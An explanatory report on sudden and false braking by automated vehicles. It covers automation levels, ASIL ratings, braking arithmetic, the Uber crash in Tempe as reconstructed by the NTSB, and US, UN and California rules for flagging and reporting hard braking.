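# Sudden braking by automated vehicles, and when a person should review it

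## Automation levels, safety ratings and the points at which a human can check

Sudden braking by an automated vehicle is hard deceleration commanded by software rather than a human driver. It is often the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. Engineers call hard braking false when the hazard was absent or didn't require it, and most drivers know this as phantom braking. The danger is mainly that another vehicle will hit the braking vehicle from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to research that appears in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That figure doesn't show who was at fault or how many of the vehicles had braked unnecessarily.

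A vehicle's own data will usually show that it braked, but someone has to judge whether it was right to brake. In an ordinary car, the driver does this on the spot. A driverless taxi has no driver to do it, and these taxis now travel long distances. Waymo, which runs such taxis, covered 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

A vehicle's "safety level" can mean either of two largely unrelated scales, neither of which measures how safe the vehicle is. SAE levels run from 0 to 5 and describe how the human and the machine divide the driving. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D and describe how rigorously engineers must build a function, given the harm its failure could cause.

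### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

The 0-to-5 scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, lorry and aerospace industries. Engineers usually call the document J3016, after its number. J3016 bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, which is all the real-time work of driving in traffic, including steering, braking, watching the surroundings and responding to what appears there, but not choosing the destination.

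| SAE level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1, driver assistance | Human, with help on steering or speed | Human | Human |
| 2, partial automation | Human, with help on steering and speed | Human | Human |
| 3, conditional automation | Automated driving system | Automated driving system | Human in the driver's seat, on request |
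| 4, high automation | Automated driving system, under set conditions | Automated driving system | Automated driving system |
| 5, full automation | Automated driving system, wherever a human could drive | Automated driving system | Automated driving system |

SAE International does not assign an automation level to the automatic emergency braking in many ordinary cars, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role. From Level 3 upwards, the same sudden braking counts as part of driving rather than as a separate safety aid, because avoiding collisions is part of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged.

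The biggest change on the scale is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and hold its speed for an hour, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver the whole time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, from NewlyPossible.org, offers a useful test: anyone who has to pay attention is driving.

At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must remain available. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent edition of J3016, gives the example of a feature that drives in dense motorway traffic and needs a human again once the traffic clears. This person is called the "fallback-ready user". *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated in April 2026, requires the person to sit in the driver's seat, be able to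 operate the vehicle and be receptive to a request to intervene. The amount of warning the person gets is vague. SAE International's since-superseded *J3016* (2016) required the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the person to take over.

A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it must deal with its own failures. It does so only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 system has no such limits, at least on roads that a human could manage.

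The automation levels describe the role that each party is designed to play, which SAE International states is not necessarily how that party performs. A Level 4 vehicle is therefore not necessarily safer than a Level 2 vehicle. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Similarly, frequent braking for shadows does not change a vehicle's Level 4 classification. The level also does not indicate how difficult the driving is. A shuttle that moves slowly around a closed campus and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be Level 4.

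California's DMV uses automation levels to decide which vehicles its rules cover, and separately requires evidence of safety. A company must drive at least 50,000 test miles before deploying an ordinary-sized automated car. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe. If anything, mistakes are more serious at a higher level, because it removes the person who might have caught them.

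### What an ASIL rates

ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, defines ASILs. An analyst places a hazard, such as unwanted braking, in an operating situation, then scores the worst outcome on three inputs.

Severity is the harm to people, from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate) and S2 (severe, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or death). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, from E0 ("incredible", meaning extremely unlikely) to E4 (high probability). Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm, and a higher number means they are less likely to avoid it, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

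ISO presents the result as a matrix, which is equivalent to adding the input scores. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any input, requires only the manufacturer's ordinary quality management.

Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a fault applies the brakes fully, slowing it at 8 m/s². Another car is following one second behind, a gap of 30 metres. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By then the front car is travelling 12 m/s slower than the rear car, and this difference stays the same while both are braking. The rear car hits the front one 3.25 seconds after the fault began, at a closing speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the gap had been two seconds, the cars would not have collided.

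For severity, the analyst has to assume the worst case. The vehicle behind might be a motorcycle or a loaded lorry, so the rating is S3. Cars spend a good deal of time on motorways with a vehicle behind them, which suggests an exposure rating of E4, or perhaps E3 if the analyst counts only close following. Controllability will be the most disputed rating. ISO counts everyone involved, including people outside the vehicle, so the rating depends on how alert the driver behind is as well as what the driver in front can do. C2 is fair if those drivers would normally cope, but braking that comes without warning and that nobody can override warrants C3.

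The strictest classification, S3 with E4 and C3, adds up to ten and gives ASIL D. Lowering either exposure or controllability by one point gives C, and lowering both by one point gives B. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015) gives guidance for passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The Federal Transit Administration, the US agency for public transport, reports that this guidance rates excessive braking as B to C. C looks like the most defensible rating for the motorway case, though a careful analyst could choose B or D.

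Analysts can also get a lower ASIL by describing the situation too narrowly. If they specify a motorway at night, in the rain, with a lorry one second behind, each detail makes the situation rarer and lowers the exposure score. ISO requires situations broad enough to prevent this, as the Federal Transit Administration notes in its study of automated functions on city buses. That study also shows how much the rating depends on the driver. The agency treated bus operators as trained experts who can control a vehicle after a failure better than ordinary motorists can, which lowered the ASILs. The same reasoning points to higher ASILs when there is no driver, because no one aboard can ease the brakes and controllability depends entirely on people in other vehicles.

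A more basic limitation for false braking is that an ASIL concerns malfunctions. ISO excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing has broken. If every sensor and processor works to specification but the software mistakes a cloud of steam for a wall, the car brakes hard unnecessarily even though no component has failed. An engineer could meet every ASIL requirement for the brakes and still produce that car. California's DMV therefore asks for evidence on "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function" as separate parts of a safety case.

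Outsiders can't rely much on ASIL classifications, because most makers of light vehicles keep theirs private for competitive and liability reasons. The Federal Transit Administration found this when it tried to compare the makers' classifications with its own.

### Fallback, stopping and remote help

Emergency braking is part of the ordinary driving task, like keeping in lane, so a driverless vehicle that brakes hard for a cyclist and then drives on has not used its fallback. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines fallback as the response to a failure that stops the system from driving reliably, or to the vehicle's leaving its operational design domain. Either a human takes over the driving, or the human or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.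 A hard stop therefore does not by itself trigger the procedures that summon a human after a failure, even if the stop was a mistake.

A vehicle can stop safely and still block traffic. Waymo's taxis did this in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals and the taxis stopped in the road.

The California DMV strictly distinguishes between two kinds of remote help for such a vehicle. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may also alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, but the vehicle does the driving throughout. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time.

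Neither can do much about an emergency stop already under way. The car in the motorway example stops from full speed in under four seconds, and it travels three metres in each tenth of a second before the brakes take effect. A remote person would have to receive the pictures, make sense of them and send a reply within that time. The California DMV sensibly requires companies to state the average and maximum delay on the link to their remote assistants, but the human would be too slow even with no delay.

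### Where a person can still check

Someone might examine an emergency intervention at three points. A driver can judge it as it happens, a remote person before the vehicle moves on, and a reviewer later from the recorded data. Which of these checks are possible depends on the vehicle's level of automation.

| | Driver, during the braking | Remote person, before the vehicle continues | Reviewer, afterwards |
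|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Yes; the driver should already be watching | Unnecessary; the driver decides | Yes, if the data survive |
| Level 3 | Hardly; the user may be looking elsewhere | Usually unnecessary; the user can decide | Yes, if the data survive |
| Level 4, no driver aboard | No | Only if the vehicle asks or a rule makes it wait | Yes, if the data survive |

At Level 2, the driver can check the system's braking, but only to a limited extent. To cancel a false stop, the driver has to notice it, look for a hazard, conclude there isn't one and override the brakes, all within a second or two. The driver does see the road directly, though, and so has a fair idea afterwards of whether the braking made sense.

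Drivers' interventions are harder to use as evidence. California used to collect a report each time a test driver switched off the automation for safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped these reports because they mixed precautionary and routine interventions with actual failures, and so gave no meaningful insight into safety.

At Level 3, a person has almost no chance to check sudden braking as it happens. Several seconds' notice to take over is reasonable at the end of a traffic jam but too long when a child is in the road, so the ADS must brake by itself, and the user learns of it by feeling the car brake. Because the user is still in the car, they can look around once it has stopped and take over if something seems wrong.

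Companies often test Level 4 vehicles with a trained driver at the wheel. The California DMV expects this driver to watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. The vehicle is still Level 4, but a person can check its braking as it happens, which isn't possible when the driver's seat is empty.

When no one is in the driver's seat, a remote assistant could in principle look at the scene before the vehicle moves again after a stop. A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why this could help. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the California State Assembly, the car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. But California defines remote assistance as help with situations that the vehicle cannot manage. When a vehicle brakes unnecessarily and then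 carries on, its software detects no such situation, so nothing prompts a request for help.

Review after the event is the only human check that is always possible for a driverless vehicle, provided that someone keeps the data and examines it. Under the California DMV's rules, a company applying to deploy a Level 3 system reports system failures, while a company applying at Level 4 or 5 reports vehicles that got stuck on the road. Both must also report braking events from the previous twelve months, meaning stops above a set threshold of force and duration, whether or not the braking was justified.

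A list of hard stops doesn't show whether each one was justified. If fleets keep growing, people won't be able to study every stop, and many stops will be uninteresting. When no driver is present, which interventions should a person examine, how soon, and for whom? The review could happen before the vehicle moves again or at some point before the next permit application. The audience matters because an engineer looking for a software fault, a regulator deciding on a permit and an injured cyclist want different information from the same four seconds of data.

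## How an automated vehicle decides to brake hard, and how it errs

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling along a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. Unless the taxi slows down, it will reach the cyclist in 1.3 seconds. Within that time its software has to detect the cyclist, work out where they are heading, choose a response and apply the brakes. A mistake at any step can cause an unnecessary stop or a collision.

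### From the sensors to the brakes

Zoox, which builds and operates its own robotaxis, divides its driving software into localization, perception, prediction, planning and control (Zoox, 2026). Other developers need software that does the same jobs, but they divide it differently.

Localization establishes where the taxi is on its map, and perception identifies objects from sensor readings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds of sensor. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures shape and distance precisely. Cameras pick up colours and writing, so the software can tell a red light from a green one. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. While the van still hides most of the bicycle, these sensors may detect little more than its front wheel. The software combines the readings and classifies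 the object, for example as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.

Prediction depends on the object's class, because a cyclist may cross the lane within a second or two while a bollard will stay where it is. The software works out several paths the cyclist might take. Planning then looks for a trajectory (a path and a speed at each point along it) that keeps clear of them. If easing off or steering slightly isn't enough, the plan will include hard braking, and the control software sends the command to the brakes. The cycle repeats continually, so a vehicle may begin to slow gently and then brake much harder as the cyclist's path becomes clearer.

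Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that covers most of this chain. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions. Another, a vision-language model, uses general knowledge to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. Waymo acknowledges that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. In an emergency, the taxi therefore brakes based on a quick interpretation of the scene, and any more careful interpretation comes later.

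Waymo's taxis make these decisions on board within milliseconds, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). They carry two computing units, and either can take over if the other has a fault. This protects against broken hardware, but it wouldn't help if both units ran software that mistook steam for a wall.

Zoox has reported two opposite problems that both seem to be errors of prediction rather than detection. In April 2024, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle. Zoox told the US road safety regulator that its software wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the opposite problem, in software that the company used until April 2025. When another car crept out of a driveway, the software could be overconfident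 in its prediction of that car's movements, leaving a Zoox vehicle travelling at over 40 mph unable to avoid it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) acknowledges that poor sensing at close range can also cause unexpected braking.

### How hard the taxi must brake

Engineers often describe the urgency of a situation by its time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For the taxi and the cyclist this is 20/15, or 1.3 seconds. The measure is simple, but it doesn't show whether the brakes can prevent the crash. For that, the useful quantity is the required deceleration:

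a = v²/(2d)

Here v is the closing speed and d is the distance left. If the taxi's brakes took full effect immediately, it would need a deceleration of 225/40, or 5.6 m/s². But the software takes time to respond and the brakes take time to build up force, and the taxi covers 1.5 metres in every tenth of a second. The table assumes that the road allows a deceleration of at most 8 m/s².

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Deceleration required | Result |
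|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 5.6 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 0.2 s | 17 m | 6.6 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 9.0 m/s² | Hits the cyclist at 5 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 5 m | 22.5 m/s² | Hits the cyclist at 12 m/s |

In the third row, braking at 8 m/s² over 12.5 metres reduces the square of the speed by 200, to 25, so the impact speed is 5 m/s. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would hit the cyclist before braking.

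A faster vehicle also has to start braking earlier. Full braking can prevent a collision only if it starts while the time to collision is at least v/(2a), where v is the vehicle's speed and a is its deceleration. At 8 m/s² of deceleration, that is 0.9 seconds for a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s. The hazard is then further away in both distance and time, so the evidence for it is usually weaker.

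### The vehicle behind

Now suppose there was no cyclist and the taxi brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag. A car is following one second behind, as in the motorway example, which at this speed is a gap of 15 metres. If its driver also takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the car hits the taxi at about 11 m/s (39 km/h), nearly as fast as on the motorway. To avoid a collision, a driver who brakes as hard as the vehicle in front needs a gap at least as long as the distance covered while reacting, here 22.5 metres.

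Gentler or shorter braking makes a large difference. If the taxi slowed at 4 m/s² instead, the same driver could brake at 8 m/s² and never come closer than 6 metres. If the taxi braked at 8 m/s² but released the brakes after half a second, the driver would still have a 10-metre gap when they reacted, and would need to slow by only 4 m/s to match the taxi's speed. Software that keeps checking the scene while it brakes can make a false alarm much less dangerous by releasing the brakes early.

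Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. Its vehicles had 57 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 44% fewer than the expected 102. The significant reductions for other types of crash ranged from 69% to 96%. Unnecessary braking may partly explain why the reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes. But an automated vehicle has little control over how closely other people follow it, and the two causes can't be separated using crash totals alone.

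It is also not always obvious when hard braking is unnecessary. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes a Waymo taxi in Phoenix that braked suddenly for a cat. Several cars then ran into the taxi and into one another, and an airbag went off, though no person was hurt. The taxi had correctly detected the cat. Whether a cat justifies hard braking with traffic close behind depends on priorities, so better sensors would not resolve it.

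#### A formula for a safe gap

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an influential attempt to define safe distances mathematically. No vehicle can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway can't stop other vehicles from driving into it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the automated vehicle never causes a crash. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the goal as a set of rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

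For one vehicle following another, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum safe distance, which in slightly simpler notation is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front vehicles are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates at its maximum rate, a, during the response time. It then brakes at b_min, the lowest deceleration that others can rely on it to reach, while the front vehicle brakes at b_max, its maximum deceleration. The first two terms are the distance that the rear vehicle covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance. If the total is negative, the required gap is zero.

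In one example, two vehicles travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and the front vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres. If the rear vehicle also brakes at 8 m/s², the third term halves and the required gap falls below 10 metres.

This choice directly affects false braking. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the reaction RSS prescribes, called the proper response, is to brake at the maximum comfortable rate when the gap is about to become too small. If a car changes lanes and ends up 15 metres ahead, the vehicle has to brake under the cautious assumption but can carry on under the other. Both cases use the same mathematics and differ only in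 a number that an engineer chose.

The proof also requires other road users to follow the rules. The driver 15 metres behind the taxi did not, because they needed a gap of 22.5 metres. Under RSS that driver is responsible for the collision, since a follower has to leave room for the hardest possible braking, whatever the reason for it. This rule is sensible for followers, but a vehicle could always comply with it and still brake for plastic bags every day.

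### Why preventing more collisions causes more false braking

The software estimates how likely a collision is, and its designers choose how high that estimate must be before the vehicle brakes hard. Suppose there are 10,000 encounters in which something might move into the vehicle's path, and in ten of them it does. With a high threshold, the vehicle might brake for eight of those ten and for ten of the harmless encounters. With a lower threshold, it might brake for nine of the ten and for 100 of the harmless ones, preventing one more collision but causing 90 more false stops. These figures are invented, but real emergencies are rare, so even a small increase in the rate of false alarms can cause a lot of unnecessary braking.

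In principle, designers can find the right threshold by comparing the harms. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm of failing to brake for a real hazard and F the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when:

p M > (1 − p) F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If a missed hazard is 50 times as harmful as a false stop, the vehicle should brake whenever p, the probability that the hazard is real, is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a lorry is close behind, a false stop might be ten times as harmful as before, which raises the threshold to 1/6, or about 17%. A good system should therefore account for what is behind the vehicle, as careful human drivers do.

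A vehicle that braked at exactly the 2% threshold would find no hazard 49 times out of 50, but every decision to brake would have been sound given the information it had. A reviewer who checks only whether the hazard was real will therefore mark good decisions as faults.

Designers can also have the vehicle wait for more evidence before it brakes hard, but as the earlier table shows, half a second of waiting can turn a safe stop into a collision. Only better sensing and prediction can reduce both kinds of error. Moving the threshold for hard braking reduces one kind but increases the other, and a company might be tempted to raise it when it shouldn't if a regulator counts its hard stops.

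### A second system that can brake

Some developers put a separate safety layer beside the main planner to catch its mistakes before the vehicle acts on them. Zoox uses a collision checker with its own perception and algorithms. It determines whether the planned trajectory is safe and intervenes if it isn't. The Next Web (2026) called this arrangement "genuinely unusual". Waymo uses an "independent onboard validation layer", which checks each of the main system's proposed trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as a "hard backstop" against trajectories that break a limit or risk a collision.

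How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that model fails to detect the cyclist, the validation layer may be missing the same information. Zoox's separate perception seems to protect better against this, although two programs may still fail together if they rely on the same fogged camera.

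Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars is a backup for an inattentive driver. It monitors the road ahead and usually warns the driver before it brakes, but it has no access to the driver's plans. A collision checker or validation layer, which backs up software, has no driver to warn, but it can examine the software's plan and reject a dangerous manoeuvre before the vehicle begins it.

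The second layer also affects the balance between missed and false braking. Suppose the main system misses one hazard in 100, and the second layer misses one in ten of those. If either system can brake on its own, the vehicle misses only one hazard in 1,000, but it makes nearly all the false stops of both. Requiring the two systems to agree would reduce false stops but increase missed hazards. For a vehicle with nobody aboard to step in, letting either system brake seems clearly better, but the designers then have to keep the second layer's false alarms very rare.

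Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo says that it tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard. Axios points out that Waymo has an interest in strict standards, because they favour the company with the longest record. Still, a system without distinct steps is likely to make an investigator's job harder, because it is difficult to discover why a vehicle braked if it kept no record of how it classified an object.

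### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's developmental ADS, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

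| Seconds before impact | What the ADS classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
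| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated someone walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be standing still. The designers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

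With 1.5 seconds left, the ADS planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. The ADS then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had introduced it because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The fear itself was reasonable. In the previous 18 months the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind.

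Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², although local police calculated that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. Uber let the braking build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The ADS would brake at its limit only if doing so could prevent the collision. When the one-second suppression ended, braking at the limit could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had made the testing more dangerous. This seems right, because people are more likely to survive slower impacts.

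The Volvo's own AEB could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its AEB avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the AEB's performance, since they come from the manufacturer and assume sensors that work perfectly, but they still suggest that the AEB Uber had disabled could well have saved her.

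The operator was Uber's main safeguard in an emergency. She looked down for about five seconds at the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up one second before the impact. The ADS gave her no warning when action suppression began. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

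Uber had evidence of this tendency before the crash. A camera in each car recorded the operator, and over the previous year the company's occasional checks of the video had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at the recordings of this operator, who spent about a third of the driving time on the crash trip looking down. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

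Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later with substantial changes. It gradually removed action suppression, let the ADS brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions. Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's AEB could stay on, and the two companies agreed on which system should take priority. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

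Uber reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed the delay. This is encouraging, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A vehicle at that speed can wait longer before braking and still stop in time, so the result doesn't show that the earlier fear of false alarms was unfounded at 45 mph.

### The rules on emergency braking

When the NTSB reported in 2019, the US had no mandatory standard for AEB or for automated driving systems. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers AEB in new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarizes its requirements. A vehicle must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight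 and in the dark. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

Carmakers object that it goes too far. The head of their main US trade association said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The arithmetic partly supports this complaint. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 62 mph and braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle. At that point, some drivers will be about to change lanes.

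The standard addresses false activation with two staged tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration to the driver's own braking in either test.

Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, and small-volume manufacturers have another year, but this timetable may change. The trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was drafting an amendment to give most manufacturers two more years. The 2029 deadline still stood in April 2026, when Harris and colleagues were writing.

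UN Regulation 152, in force since January 2020, is the equivalent for cars and light vans in the many countries, not including the US, that apply UN vehicle rules. It requires AEB systems to be capable of commanding a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², and requires manufacturers to design them to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent.

Both rules assume a driver who can respond to a warning, and both test a vehicle before it goes on sale. Neither limits how often a vehicle may brake unnecessarily once it is on the road. A car could pass every test and still brake for shadows on a particular bridge, and the regulator would find out only if someone recorded and reported those stops.

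## How sudden braking is flagged, recorded and reported

An automated vehicle measures its own speed many times a second, so software can easily find the moments when it braked hard. It is harder to decide which of those moments to count, how much data to keep about each one and who should receive it. California took a year to finish a rule that settles these questions, and approved it on 28 April 2026. Companies testing automated vehicles there must now report hard braking even when there is no collision.

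### How a trigger works

A trigger is a condition that software checks against a stream of measurements. A trigger for sudden braking needs more than a deceleration threshold, which alone would flag too many events. For example, a pothole may jolt an accelerometer past 10 m/s² for a twentieth of a second, which amounts to a speed loss of only half a metre per second. Engineers therefore add a minimum duration, average the readings over a short window or require a minimum loss of speed.

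A flag can be triggered by either the deceleration that the software commands or the deceleration that the vehicle achieves. On dry tarmac the two differ little. On ice, where tyres may allow only 1 or 2 m/s², the software could command a full emergency stop without the vehicle ever reaching a threshold of 5 m/s². A trigger based on commands would catch that stop, but it would also flag commands that the software cancelled before the brakes had built up much force.

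Once a stop meets the condition, the vehicle has to save data from before the braking began, because that data shows why it braked. Recorders usually do this with a buffer, which is memory that the vehicle constantly overwrites. The trigger copies the buffer to storage that won't be overwritten, and recording may continue for a few more seconds. A buffer that is too short can lose early errors. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a five-second buffer would have lost the first misclassification.

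California requires more than that, but only for collisions. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for its deployment rules defines a data recorder that stores information from the vehicle's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. If a taxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind just manages to stop, the recorder requirement does not oblige the company to keep the data that would reveal the shadow, because there was no collision. The company may well choose to keep it anyway.

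A braking trigger also misses every failure to brake. Uber's vehicle in Tempe began to slow only in the last fifth of a second, and only gently, so a search for hard braking would have found nothing before the impact. Investigators examined the trip because of the collision. If the pedestrian had jumped clear, a list of hard stops would not have included the near miss.

### The threshold that California first proposed

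The California DMV published the first version of its proposed reporting rule in April 2025. According to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, that version would have required companies to report any braking on a public road that exceeded 0.5 g (half the acceleration due to gravity, or 4.9 m/s²) and slowed the vehicle by 7 mph (3.1 m/s) within one second.

The department took the threshold from research and insurance practice. It cited a 2018 review by Kamla and colleagues, who found that thresholds for passenger cars in cities clustered around 0.5 g. Mao and colleagues reported in 2021 that 0.47 g was the best threshold for identifying problem drivers. The department also pointed to American Family Insurance, which found that customers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash, and to safety scores some manufacturers have developed for their own vehicles.

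Apart from those scores, the evidence is about human drivers. A person who brakes hard has often noticed something late, and the department quoted Feng and colleagues (2023) on this point. Software that brakes hard because it mistakes steam for a wall has made a different error, and may have reacted very promptly. The department had to pick a number, and the human studies are a reasonable basis for it, but they don't show that the same number separates good automated driving from bad.

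### How the threshold changed

Companies objected that the reports would fill up with harmless stops, and the department largely gave way. It published a new threshold in December 2025, in the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), and kept it in the final rule, section 227.66. A company must report a braking event when all of these conditions hold:

- The vehicle is driving itself on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher.
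- It brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds.
- The braking reduces its speed by at least 3 m/s.

The required deceleration hardly changed, rising from 4.9 to 5 m/s², and the required loss of speed also stayed nearly the same. The final rule adds a minimum duration, which excludes braking that exceeds the deceleration threshold only briefly. For example, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.2 seconds and then at 3 m/s² for another 0.8 seconds loses 3.6 m/s in one second, so its maker would have had to report it under the April proposal but does not have to under the final rule.

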